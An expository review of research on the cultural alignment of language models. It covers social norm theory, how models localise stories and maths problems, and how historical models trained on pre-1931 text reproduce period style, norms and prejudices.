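# Cultural Alignment of Language Models: Style, Social Norms and How Norms Are Extracted from Text

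## Culture, style and social norms

Cultural alignment is the fit between a language model's output and the knowledge, values and norms of a stated group of people. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People ask language models for advice on ordinary life, such as how to word a condolence note, what to bring to a wedding, or whether to correct a boss in front of others. The right answer often depends on where the person asking lives and who else is present. Most research on cultural alignment comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

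A host whose guest declines more food might ask a model whether to offer again or take the guest at their word. *NORMSAGE* (Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues, 2022) used the language model GPT-3 to extract norms from dialogue, including television scripts. One extracted norm was that in India it is polite to keep offering food and drink to guests "even if they decline". A contrasting norm was that in America it is more common to let them decline. Neither came from a survey of Indians or Americans, so the pair is useful as an example but isn't evidence of how people in either country treat guests. The Indian norm came from 123 turns of dialogue in *Outsourced*, a story about an American salesman sent to India.

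Suppose the host lives in India and the extracted norm holds there. The reply can still go wrong in its style or its content. Style covers a text's wording, register, forms of address and directness, while content covers the facts, advice, judgements and events in it. The replies below are invented.

| | Norm fits (offer again) | Norm does not fit (accept the refusal) |
|---|---|---|
| Style fits | "If Meena Aunty says no to more dal, ask her once more, ji. She is only being polite." | "If Meena Aunty says no to more dal, let it be, ji. Don't ask her again." |
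| Style does not fit | "Hey there! Circle back and offer seconds again. That first 'no' is just good manners." | "Hey there! Your guest said no, so take it at face value and move on." |

The top-right reply sounds local but would leave the guest hungry. The bottom-left reply would serve the host well, even though it sounds like a foreign call centre. A test that scored only wording would wrongly rank the top-right reply higher.

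*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) found replies similar to the top-right one when it tested models on taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness in which a first refusal is often a formality. In one of its 450 scenarios, a taxi driver tells a passenger "Be my guest this time", and the passenger should insist on paying. An off-the-shelf politeness classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from Llama 3, a small open model from 2024, as polite or somewhat polite. In scenarios that called for taarof, only 41.7% of its replies followed Persian etiquette, and a typical mistake was to accept the offer politely but immediately.

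That gap needs careful interpretation because the classifier detects general courtesy, so a high score does not mean that a reply sounded Persian. Native Persian speakers usually gave the expected kind of answer (81.8% of the time), but some Iranians may respond differently. A small model from 2024 is also a poor guide to current ones. Still, the result shows that a model can word its replies courteously far more often than it behaves correctly.

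### What a norm is

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about how to behave in a given situation, usually upheld by approval and disapproval. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what people in a group commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are what they approve or disapprove of, and argues that the two can conflict. For example, most hosts in a city might offer food once and then clear the plates, yet think poorly of any host who does so. A model trained on accounts of what these hosts do would learn the opposite norm from a model trained on complaints about them.

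A value is a general aim or priority, such as hospitality or respect for elders, that does not by itself settle what to do in a situation. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) likewise distinguishes values, which "transcend specific actions and situations", from norms, which usually concern particular ones. An Indian host and an American host may prize hospitality equally, but one shows it by pressing food on the guest and the other by accepting the guest's first refusal. A model with precise data on how highly each country ranks hospitality could therefore still lack the information it needs to give the right advice.

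The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has worked out what people must believe for a norm to exist at all. Her definition appears in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*. Let R be a rule (offer again), S a type of situation (a guest declines food) and P a population. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

1. Each of these people knows that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
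2. Each prefers to follow R in such situations, on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first is an empirical expectation: enough people in P follow R. The second is a normative expectation: enough people in P think they ought to follow it. Some people need a further belief before they will comply, namely that those others may reward or punish them.

The preference to follow a social norm is conditional on what other people do and expect. A host who presses food on guests would stop wanting to if other hosts gave it up, or if guests no longer expected it. Tooth brushing is not a social norm in this sense, because people brush their teeth whatever their neighbours do. Moral rules are not conditional in this way either. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, notes that "nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse for skipping one's dues, whereas "my fellow soldiers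 did it" does not excuse killing prisoners. Legal rules differ from social norms in that a state makes them and backs them with formal penalties, while the penalties for breaking a social norm are informal, such as gossip, ridicule and ostracism.

On this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody visibly follows it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers studied by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. An observer would have seen no favours given or returned, yet the norm of returning favours explained why they worked at night. Prohibitions are also hard to detect, because there is nothing to observe when people obey them. Learning norms from text presents a similar problem, because people seldom write down what everyone takes for granted.

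People can also be wrong about their own group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the same landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A perceived norm is what a person believes others approve of, and it may differ from both that person's own view and everyone else's. In Bicchieri's account, the perceived norm has the larger influence on behaviour. Survey respondents may therefore answer "Should a host offer again?" differently from "Would people here expect a host to offer again?"

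Her definition is stricter than common usage because it covers only situations where people's interests partly conflict. She counts rules of etiquette as conventions, which people follow because they want to coordinate, as they do when driving on the right. Whether the second offer of food is a social norm in her sense depends on whether the host would rather not make it. NLP researchers use the term more loosely. Fung and colleagues, for instance, include social conventions such as shaking hands with an opponent after losing.

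### Where norms sit in a culture

*Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes four elements of culture that affect language. Linguistic form and style is how people express things. For example, a Polish speaker can offer help in the imperative, while an English speaker would find that rude and ask a question instead. Common ground is the knowledge that speakers assume others share, including how they categorise things. The Danish word *kop*, for instance, could refer to what English speakers call a cup or a mug. Aboutness is what people care to talk about. NLP researchers often use beer reviews as test material, but these have little relevance where nobody drinks beer. Objectives and values include the goals people strive for. The paper discusses norms under this heading because values shape what a group accepts as normal behaviour.

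The dinner table example involves all four categories. The phrasing of a second offer is style, and knowing that a first "no" may be a ritual is common ground. Whether refusals of food are worth discussing at all is aboutness, and the wish to honour a guest is a value. The scheme has no separate category for the rule "offer again", which is a problem if the host needs that rule.

A later survey, *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025), lists norms and morals separately from values and puts styles and registers in a different branch. It also argues that earlier NLP work neglected social interaction, and it adds entries for the relationship between speakers and the setting they are in. Relationship and setting matter a good deal for norms. In the Persian scenarios, for example, an employee should at first decline coffee from the boss, but a chief executive should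 not decline a traditional tea that an employee has brought for everyone.

Hershcovich and colleagues warn that the elements of culture they describe are hard to separate. Levels of formality in Japanese reflect the hierarchy of Japanese society, so a choice of wording can itself follow or break a social norm. They also warn against equating a language with a culture. English speakers do not share a single set of norms, and the Nordic countries have a fairly uniform culture across several languages. A claim of cultural alignment therefore has to name the group it refers to, and "English speakers" is too broad.

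### Norms as sentences, and models that use them

Programs need norms in written form, usually as rules of thumb, which are single sentences that join a judgement to an action. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101*, give the example "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". They asked crowd workers to write such rules as if teaching a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense on its own without being too vague or too narrow. A rule against refusing to share your macaroni cheese with your younger brother, for example, was too narrow. For a dinner, a rule of thumb would be "It is polite to offer food again when a guest declines."

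The format is easy to store and compare, but it doesn't record who holds a norm or how widely, so Forbes and colleagues had workers estimate separately how many people would agree with each rule. A list of rules also doesn't settle which rule should take priority. For "punching a friend who stole from me", their examples include a rule against injuring people, a rule against stealing, and one that allows wanting revenge. The term "descriptive" can also cause confusion. Forbes and colleagues apply it to these sentences because they record people's judgements without endorsing them, but most of the sentences are injunctive in Cialdini and colleagues' sense, since they express approval or disapproval.

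Four terms recur in this research. Pretraining is the first, large-scale stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text using an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Prompting steers a trained model through its input text, for example with "Answer for a host in Lucknow", without changing the model. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A judge model is a language model that scores another model's output.

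The taarof study used GPT-4 to judge whether each reply met the expected behaviour, giving it the scenario, the reply and a description of that behaviour. Its verdicts matched human labels on 94% of 50 sampled replies. The researchers had drawn the descriptions from academic and cultural sources and had native speakers check them. A model used this way can reliably apply a norm it is given, but it can't be used to check whether the norm is right.

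### Two views of culture in text

The first view, which could be called the expression view, holds that culture in text is a matter of how things are said. On this view, a text belongs to a culture if it has the right names, idioms, foods and forms of address, even if the underlying message doesn't change. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) describe a way of writing that fits this view, which they call templated localization. The writer inserts cultural markers, or words that signal a culture, into a story that is otherwise the same for everyone. In their example, Mark buys a sandwich after baseball practice in Chicago, and Biren buys a samosa after cricket practice in Bangalore. Both get too much change and return it.

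Bhatt and colleagues accept templates where the aim is to keep the content and make it more relatable, but they do not recommend them as a general method. They worry that templates spread one set of plots and values under many local names, and they contrast this with holistic localization, which also changes the plot, setting, themes and values. The expression view has a fair case here, because much of what people ask a model has the same correct answer everywhere, and a story about returning extra change may need only new names.

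The norms view holds that changing a text's style is not enough, because norms also govern what it should advise, include or leave unsaid. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this view, stating that cultural alignment requires models to infer norms that are often implicit in a scenario. In its example, a user asks for advice about sunscreen without mentioning clothes. A model given the relevant norms adds recommendations on what to wear, which rewording the original advice would not have produced.

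The two views make different predictions about the host's question. If expression is what matters, a model that has mastered the local way of talking should make few other mistakes. If norms matter separately, some of even a fluent model's replies will sound right but give bad advice, and supplying the norm should change the advice. The taarof result supports the norms view for ritual offers and refusals, where taking the words literally leads to the wrong act, but it doesn't show how often ordinary requests have this problem.

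## What changes when a model is asked to write for another culture

In a June 2026 study, Bhatt and colleagues asked models for the same children's story many times, changing only the reader's nationality, to find out how much culture the models put into their writing. They then worked out which words made the stories differ, and concluded that most of the difference lies in names, foods and other cultural markers. That is probably right for the models they tested, but their evidence is less direct than it first appears.

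### Two ways to localize a story

Mark's sandwich and Biren's samosa were an example of templated localization. Bhatt and colleagues use another pair of stories about honesty to illustrate holistic localization. The plot changes along with the markers, so swapping words would not turn one story into the other. Mark buys coffee and a bagel in Pittsburgh, counts his change on the pavement, and returns an extra five-dollar bill to an embarrassed cashier. Biren, who drives an auto-rickshaw in Mumbai, is tired and almost home when he notices a passenger's bag in the back and makes a U-turn to return it.

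The two stories differ in the job, the city and the temptation, but both teach the same rule about other people's property. The pair therefore shows a change of plot better than a change of norm. A version that also varied the norm might be about whether Biren should accept a reward.

### Removing the markers

To detect templates, Bhatt and colleagues remove the words that give a nationality away and check how alike the remaining text is. They first score every word by its normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) with each nationality. NPMI compares how often a word and a nationality occur together with how often they would do so by chance. The standard formula for a word *w* and a nationality *c* is:

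NPMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ p(*w*, *c*) / ( p(*w*) × p(*c*) ) ] ÷ [ −log p(*w*, *c*) ]

Here p(*w*) is the word's share of all the text, p(*c*) is the share of all the text that belongs to stories for that nationality, and p(*w*, *c*) is the share of all the text made up of that word in those stories. The score is 0 when there is no association, rises towards 1 as the association strengthens, and is negative when the word is rarer in those stories than chance would predict.

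Suppose a collection holds a million words, a tenth of them in stories for Indian children. These counts are invented:

| Word | Uses in all stories | Uses in Indian stories | Observed ÷ expected | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| samosa | 200 | 180 | 9 | 0.25 |
| honest | 2,000 | 200 | 1 | 0 |
| snow | 200 | 2 | 0.1 | −0.18 |

For "samosa", p(*w*, *c*) is 0.00018. If *w* and *c* were independent, it would be 0.0002 × 0.1 = 0.00002. The ratio is 9, its natural logarithm is 2.20, and dividing that by 8.62 gives 0.25.

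Bhatt and colleagues then mask the top *k* percent of words for each nationality, replacing each word with the same blank, and raise *k* until a classifier can no longer identify which nationality a story was written for. A small *k* should be enough if a story's culture is limited to a few markers, but many more words would have to be masked if culture shapes the whole narrative.

A classifier could also fail because the remaining text is a jumble, so a second stage measures how similar the masked stories are. One measure is the longest common substring, which is the longest unbroken run of words that two stories share, divided by story length. The other is Jaccard overlap, the number of four-word sequences that appear in both stories divided by the number that appear in either. For example, "He paid fifty rupees for a samosa" and "He paid ten dollars for a sandwich" share no four-word sequence,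 so their Jaccard overlap is 0, and their longest shared run is two words out of seven. Masking the currency, amount and food makes the sentences identical, so they score 1 on both measures.

### What was left

Bhatt and colleagues gave each of the five models a one-line prompt: "Write a children's story about *topic* for a/an *nationality* kid in English." They took 35 of their 125 topics from earlier work and drew the other 90 from well-known frameworks for comparing values, such as the World Values Survey, in which a question about corruption became the topic "corruption". With 193 nationalities and five stories per prompt, each model produced 120,625 stories.

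On the original stories from GPT-4o mini, the classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.968, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.005. Masking the top 11% of words reduced its score to the level of random guessing. For the other models, this took between 9% and 17% of words. Some of the phrases that remained after masking were shared by many nationalities. "There lived a young boy named", followed by a blank, appeared in stories for all 193. "Loved to play", followed by a blank, appeared in stories for 58, and the missing word was baseball in the American stories, cricket in the Indian ones and hockey in the Canadian ones.

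The table gives the Jaccard overlap between stories on the same topic.

| Model | Words masked | Different nationalities, original | Different nationalities, masked | Same nationality, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 2.99% | 3.76% | 4.62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 1.61% | 2.06% | 2.47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.75% | 1.25% | 1.77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.93% | 1.25% | 1.41% |
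| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.18% | 2.82% | 3.79% |

Overlap rose for every model after the markers were masked, but it stayed very low. For GPT-4o mini, the longest shared run of words grew from 1.35% to 1.61% of a story's length, or from about seven words to eight in a 500-word story. The models were therefore not filling in blanks in a fixed text. Two stories for the same nationality also hardly overlapped (last column). After masking, stories for different nationalities were 71% to 89% as similar as stories for the same one, so most of the little wording they shared had nothing to do with the country.

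The headline result looks stronger than it is, partly because Bhatt and colleagues trained the classifier on unmasked stories, where names are an easy clue, and then tested it on masked ones. A classifier trained on masked stories might have picked up subtler differences. Some must exist, since same-nationality stories remain more alike after masking.

The 9% to 17% figure is also a share of distinct words pooled across all 193 nationalities. That pool includes names that appear in only a few countries' stories, so 11% of it could be a much larger share of the words used for any one country. Besides names and foods, the masked words include words for character traits, such as "punctual" and "thorough" for Germany, "industrious" for Kenya and "courteous" for Japan. Masking those words removes some of the evidence that the stories express different values.

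Bhatt and colleagues also masked an equal number of random words, and overlap between nationalities fell by 41% to 57% instead of rising. This control is weaker than it sounds, because random masking can blank out a common word in one country's stories and leave it in another's, which breaks up phrases the two share. The study has no children's stories written by people from the same brief. These would be a fairer baseline, because they might also look more alike without the names.

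### Offensive markers

Bhatt and colleagues then compared the markers with SeeGULL, a dataset of national stereotypes that people from each region have rated for offensiveness. Few markers matched. The highest share for GPT-4o mini was about 2%, for Australia, and the share for India was about 1%. Of the 61 countries with any match, 42 had markers that were neutral or inoffensive on average, and 19 had markers that were offensive on average. Most of the 19 are in the Global South, mainly in Africa and West Asia. Examples from GPT-4o mini include "violent" for Syria and "beggar" for Bangladesh.

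The country rankings probably depend on very few words. Each stereotype's score is an average over three raters, and the ten highest country averages for GPT-4o mini are all multiples of one third, which is what a single matching word would produce. The method also ignores context, so "violent" counts the same whether it describes a storm or a people. The regional pattern is a reason to read the stories for those countries, but it doesn't establish that the stories are offensive.

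### Do the plots and values repeat too?

Word overlap can miss a shared plot told in different words. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) examined the plots of 11,800 stories by GPT-4o mini, 50 for each of 236 countries, and found that one plot dominated. Someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds it has lost touch with its traditions, and reconnects it with them by organising a community event. In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist holds a festival and teaches them traditional dances. Norwegian stories add forest spirits, and Palestinian ones add olive trees and a conflict in which people stand firm together.

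This finding supports the template interpretation at the level where Bhatt and colleagues' measures are weakest. Stories that always reward a return to tradition repeat a value as well as a plot. But the finding rests on a close reading of the stories for four countries and samples from others, and it concerns a model that Bhatt and colleagues also tested.

A human baseline does exist for a related task. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, translated 14 plot summaries into 14 languages and had people and models write the moral of each. They instructed the models to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. Nearly all the models varied less across languages than people did. The models also leaned towards widely shared values, such as security and benevolence, and away from more contested ones, such as power and hedonism.

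However, the human differences between languages were tiny. On a scale where identical meanings score 1, morals written by people working in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and those by people working in the same language scored only 0.011 higher. If readers in Brazil and Japan mostly draw the same lesson from a story, a model that gives both the same lesson is often right. The task was to interpret stories, not write them, but the result suggests that some of the similarity among generated stories reflects real agreement between cultures.

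Stories with different plots can still express the same values. For *Same Lesson, Different Story* (Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues, 2026), four open models wrote about 13,000 stories from proverbs in 15 languages. In one story for "More haste, less speed", a candidate rushes to a job interview and fails. In its counterpart, written from a translated proverb, a café worker succeeds by staying calm. A word-overlap test would score these stories as very different, though they teach the same lesson. The researchers picked such pairs to illustrate the point, so the pairs don't show how often this happens.

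### Newer models and fuller prompts

All five models in Bhatt and colleagues' study were small or old by late 2026, and they wrote only in English. For *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), Adeeba, Khan and colleagues collected 93 Urdu stories from GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1, which were current in November 2025. The prompt specified a Pakistani cultural context. Native speakers found errors such as a village bedroom with yellow wallpaper, a rickshaw driver who says "gas station" where Pakistanis say "petrol pump", and a Muslim character whose body is cremated, although Muslims bury their dead. The cremation breaches a norm in a story with the right names and setting. Such errors were a small minority, and grammar mistakes were far more common.

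Adeeba and colleagues then had the newer GPT-5.5 correct 15 of the stories. It dealt with about 90% of the language errors but did not change the cremation or the gas station. They treat this as a limit on what the model can repair. A simpler explanation is that their instructions listed only language errors and forbade rewriting whole sentences. It is not known whether GPT-5.5 would have caught the cremation if asked about customs.

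One-line prompts may also understate how well models can write for a particular culture. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) had Claude Sonnet and Gemini write 54 short pieces in three named Indian traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. For both models, the pieces were on average closer in meaning to authentic texts from the requested tradition than to texts from the other two. The sample is small, and part of the match may come from names such as "Pabuji" that appear in both the prompts and the authentic texts. Still, "a story from the Pabuji epic" is a much more specific request than "a story for an Indian kid", and the output reflected the named tradition.

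Rathore also cites a larger study by Bhagat and colleagues, in which annotators from across India found at least one cultural misrepresentation in 88% of generated stories. The models correctly answered about 77% of direct English questions about the same material. Judging by these figures, models can often answer questions about a custom correctly but fail to apply that information when they write.

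### Easter eggs at Eid

It is easier to see what a model changes for another culture when it translates a maths problem than when it writes a story, because the problem's plot is already fixed. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) gave 60 American word problems to Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. The prompt told the model to act as a primary school teacher in India, Pakistan or Italy and to translate each problem and adapt it to the pupils' culture, without specifying what to change. The researchers tracked what happened to 6,489 names, foods, places and other items across seven languages.

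The models replaced 96% of personal names and 94% of currency names with local ones. They nearly always left school grades such as "third-graders" unchanged, although Pakistani pupils are in "Class 3" and Italian ones in "terza elementare". In Urdu and Sindhi, the model turned an Easter egg hunt into an egg-hunting competition at Eid, although egg hunts are not an Eid tradition.

The models sometimes adapted problems to the wrong country. When the prompt specified Bengali-speaking pupils in India, 77 of 101 currency references were to the taka, the currency of Bangladesh. The models seem to have inferred the culture from the language and overlooked the stated country. Personal names also became less varied. Their entropy, a measure of variety, fell by an average of 2.64 bits, which is equivalent to reducing a set of equally common names to about one-sixth of its size. A single problem about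 Aarav looks well adapted, but a textbook full of them would not reflect the variety of names in an Indian classroom.

Suchdev and Lovato recorded what the models changed but did not judge whether each change was appropriate, and neither annotator knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian. The egg hunt is a striking example, but it doesn't show how often models make such changes.

Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) did collect human judgements in *DIWALI*. They compiled a list of 8,817 items specific to Indian culture, from foods to dance forms, and had seven small open models adapt American maths problems for India. One score was the share of a model's replacements that appeared on the list. A model that replaced muffins, Christmas and beer with paratha, Diwali and ginseng would score two out of three, because ginseng is not on the list. Five Indian raters separately judged the cultural relevance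 of 50 adaptations per model, from 0 to 5.

The two measures ranked the models differently. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest share of exact matches, 93%, but the lowest human rating, 0.75. The highest rating, 2.68, went to Llama 3.1 8B, which matched only 61%. The smallest model may simply have written poor text, but its result shows that counting local words can rank the worst adaptation first. The two judge models that Sahoo and colleagues used were little better as a guide, giving Llama 3.2 1B scores of 2.7 and 3.2 for cultural relevance.

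### When new names are enough

Sahoo and colleagues also argue that the adaptations are shallow. In one problem, Billy sells DVDs to eight customers on a Tuesday. Llama 3.1 8B changed this to Rohan selling CDs on Diwali, and the researchers object that selling CDs has no meaningful connection to the festival. This seems harsh, because the day had no meaningful connection to the DVDs in the original problem either. The problem is meant to make a child add three and four, and a richer story about Diwali could make the sum harder to find.

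Word problems are the best case for surface adaptation. Their content has to stay the same, so they need a shared template. Familiar details can also help pupils. Suchdev and Lovato cite research by Ntumi and colleagues in which unfamiliar settings made word problems more mentally demanding, while familiar ones made them clearer and more engaging. Safety leaflets and software instructions also need stable content.

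Deeper adaptation risks stereotyping, because a model that gives each nationality a different plot and different values can most easily take those values from stereotypes. A story about honesty that works equally well in Chicago and Bangalore is better than one built on a false idea of how Indians regard honesty.

Surface adaptation fails when the swapped item comes with expectations about behaviour. Changing Sarah to Giulia doesn't affect what anyone in the problem should do, but changing Easter to Eid can, because people do different things on the two days. Similarly, renaming the dinner guest and serving dal would not change whether the host offers a second helping again.

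## What a model learns from a society's own writing

Models that adapt a story or a maths problem for another country mostly change names, foods and other markers. Training a model on the society's own writing might help, but the model might pick up only the society's prose style and not its outlook. Historical language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, offer a clean test because researchers control the training text and can score the model's style and content separately against surviving documents. Most of these tests use the English-speaking world of a century or more ago, which differed from today's in both how it wrote and what it approved of.

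### Imitating 1914

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) compared three ways of making a model write like an author of 1905 to 1914. They prompted GPT-4o to continue passages from the period. They fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages paired with their real continuations. They also pretrained a small model, GPT-1914, only on books published between 1880 and 1914, at an estimated cost of $1,440.

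To score style, they trained another model to guess when a passage was published, and compared its guesses for each model's output with its guesses for authentic passages. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two such distributions, *P* and *Q*, are. If *M* is their average, the formula is:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

The sums run over all possible dates. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose the date guesser places 80% of authentic passages before 1950. The divergence is 0.28 if it places 20% of a model's passages before 1950, and 0.003 if it places 75% there.

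GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example in its prompt and 0.350 with twenty, so extra examples did not help. GPT-1914 scored 0.006 and the fine-tuned model 0.002, both very close to authentic prose. But the date guesser probably relied on coarse features of style, so a passage could pass as authentic and still express ideas that nobody held in 1914.

The researchers therefore turned to human readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as Alsace, then part of Germany, and beriberi, then often explained as a fungal disease. They wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4o-mini on about 200 question-and-answer pairs at a time.

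Three experts judged whether each model answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48.3% of the answers from GPT-4o-mini, 64.2% of those from GPT-4o and 80.0% of those from the fine-tuned versions. The experts found the judging difficult, partly because they had to decide "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough". They did not rate any authentic passages, so it is unclear what score real prose would have received.

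A second test supplied that baseline by asking new experts to pick, from four unlabelled answers to each question, the one they thought came from a period source. They picked the authentic passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. Fine-tuned prose can therefore pass an automatic style test even though expert readers can still often tell it from authentic passages.

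Two details weaken the comparison. The versions that readers saw were trained on a tenth as many examples as the version that passed the style test. Readers also never saw GPT-1914, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining would have fooled them. However, *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch keep periods separate better than fine-tuned ones.

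The tests provide little evidence about norms in particular, because a reader might have rejected an answer for a wrong fact, an odd rhythm or a modern attitude, and the results don't separate these reasons.

### Talkie and a model from 1913

Larger historical models appeared in 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It was trained on 260 billion tokens, or word pieces, of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has about half as many parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913.

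Talkie's answers contain norms as well as old-fashioned prose. In a sample answer in Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), a man making social calls "should not call oftner than once a fortnight, in the winter". Rewording modern advice about visiting would not produce that rule. However, Levine and colleagues taught Talkie to converse by fine-tuning it on etiquette manuals, so it may be repeating a manual instead of inferring a norm from how people in novels and newspapers behaved.

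Talkie's moral judgements also reflect their time. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) turned questions from long-running opinion surveys into unfinished sentences for the model to complete. It described spanking a misbehaving child as "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful". The researchers sampled each item repeatedly and favoured the most frequent position, so these were not one-off answers.

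Models trained in other languages can also learn a society's prejudices along with its prose. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models on Polish text from before 1918 and prompted them with the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model produced the period's stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic analysis and invented the numbers, but it continued a neutral opening about news from Warsaw with a birth notice. These outputs show that the prejudice can surface when the topic comes up, but one sample per prompt is too few to show how often it does.

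A text in an old style can have more recent content. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Classical Chinese books from before 1840, but many books in the first version of the collection had the wrong dates. Liu notes that a preface from 1890 looks no different from one from 1790. The model trained on this version completed "The fire-wheel carriage is" with "what is now called a train". After Liu corrected the dates, a new model completed the sentence with a guess that the name came from the force of fire. Both answers are in classical style, so only their content shows that the first model was trained on later books.

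A cutoff date also does not give a model the outlook of that date. For *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One answer named Herbert Hoover as the American president, and another named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. Talkie's judgements may therefore blend attitudes from several generations.

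Later attitudes can also enter a model during training. Levine and colleagues used Claude, a modern model, to rate Talkie's replies, and they accept that this made its behaviour less true to the period. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting their fine-tuning answers to words from a period passage and common function words, but they warn that social values from after 1913 could still have leaked into their model and would be hard to detect.

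Luo and colleagues also showed how much wording affects a model's apparent common sense. From a multiple-choice test about what happens next in everyday scenes, they kept the fairly timeless scenes, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite some of them in 1800s prose. The modern model Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. The rewriting changed some details of the scenes, but unfamiliar prose probably explains most of the difference.

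### Scoring style and substance separately

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each of its 866 questions states a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897 or a theosophical magazine of 1903. The questions ask for a missing clause or sentence, a short passage or line of dialogue, or a fact. For 62 of the questions, the right answer is that a writer of the time could not have known.

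Style is scored by two classifiers, one that estimates an answer's date and one that separates authentic prose from imitations by language models. The researchers compare both scores with those of authentic passages of similar date and length, because the first classifier sometimes misdates even authentic prose.

A judge model, which is a version of Claude, scores substance by comparing answers in pairs. On 520 simpler questions, an answer passes if the judge finds it at least as good as the authentic one. On the other 346, the judge compares it with several authentic and false answers, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the wins and losses into a score. This model gives every answer *i* a strength θ*ᵢ*, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is:

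P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*))

Suppose answer A beats B in three comparisons out of four, and B beats C just as often. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap in strength of ln 3, or about 1.10. A is therefore 2.20 stronger than C, which gives odds of 9 to 1. The model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, although the judge never compared them.

One question asks for the view of an American army engineer in 1861 on whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. The two authentic passages have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, a good imitation by Claude Opus 5 has 1.34, and GPT-4o's answer has −1.65. A formula then converts each answer's distance from the authentic ones into a mark between 0 and 1, where an average authentic answer gets 0.90. GPT-4o got 0.159. It probably lost marks for writing that both guns would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", which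 suggests knowledge of what happened later.

The judge is about as reliable as one human reader. Six people ranked 90 pairs of answers. They agreed with one another 66.7% of the time and with the judge's automatic ranking 68.9% of the time. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues treat a gap between two models on the writing questions as significant only if it is at least 11 points.

### Who does best depends on the test

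The table gives the results for answers the models wrote themselves. All scores run from 0 to 100 except "years off", where a positive number means the prose sounds too modern.

| Model | Fill-in | Writing | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Years off | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| Talkie, tuned for chat | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
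| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3 | 13.2 | 25.5 | 4.8 | 105.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 13.8 | 84.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 | 14.9 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 6.6 | 24.0 |
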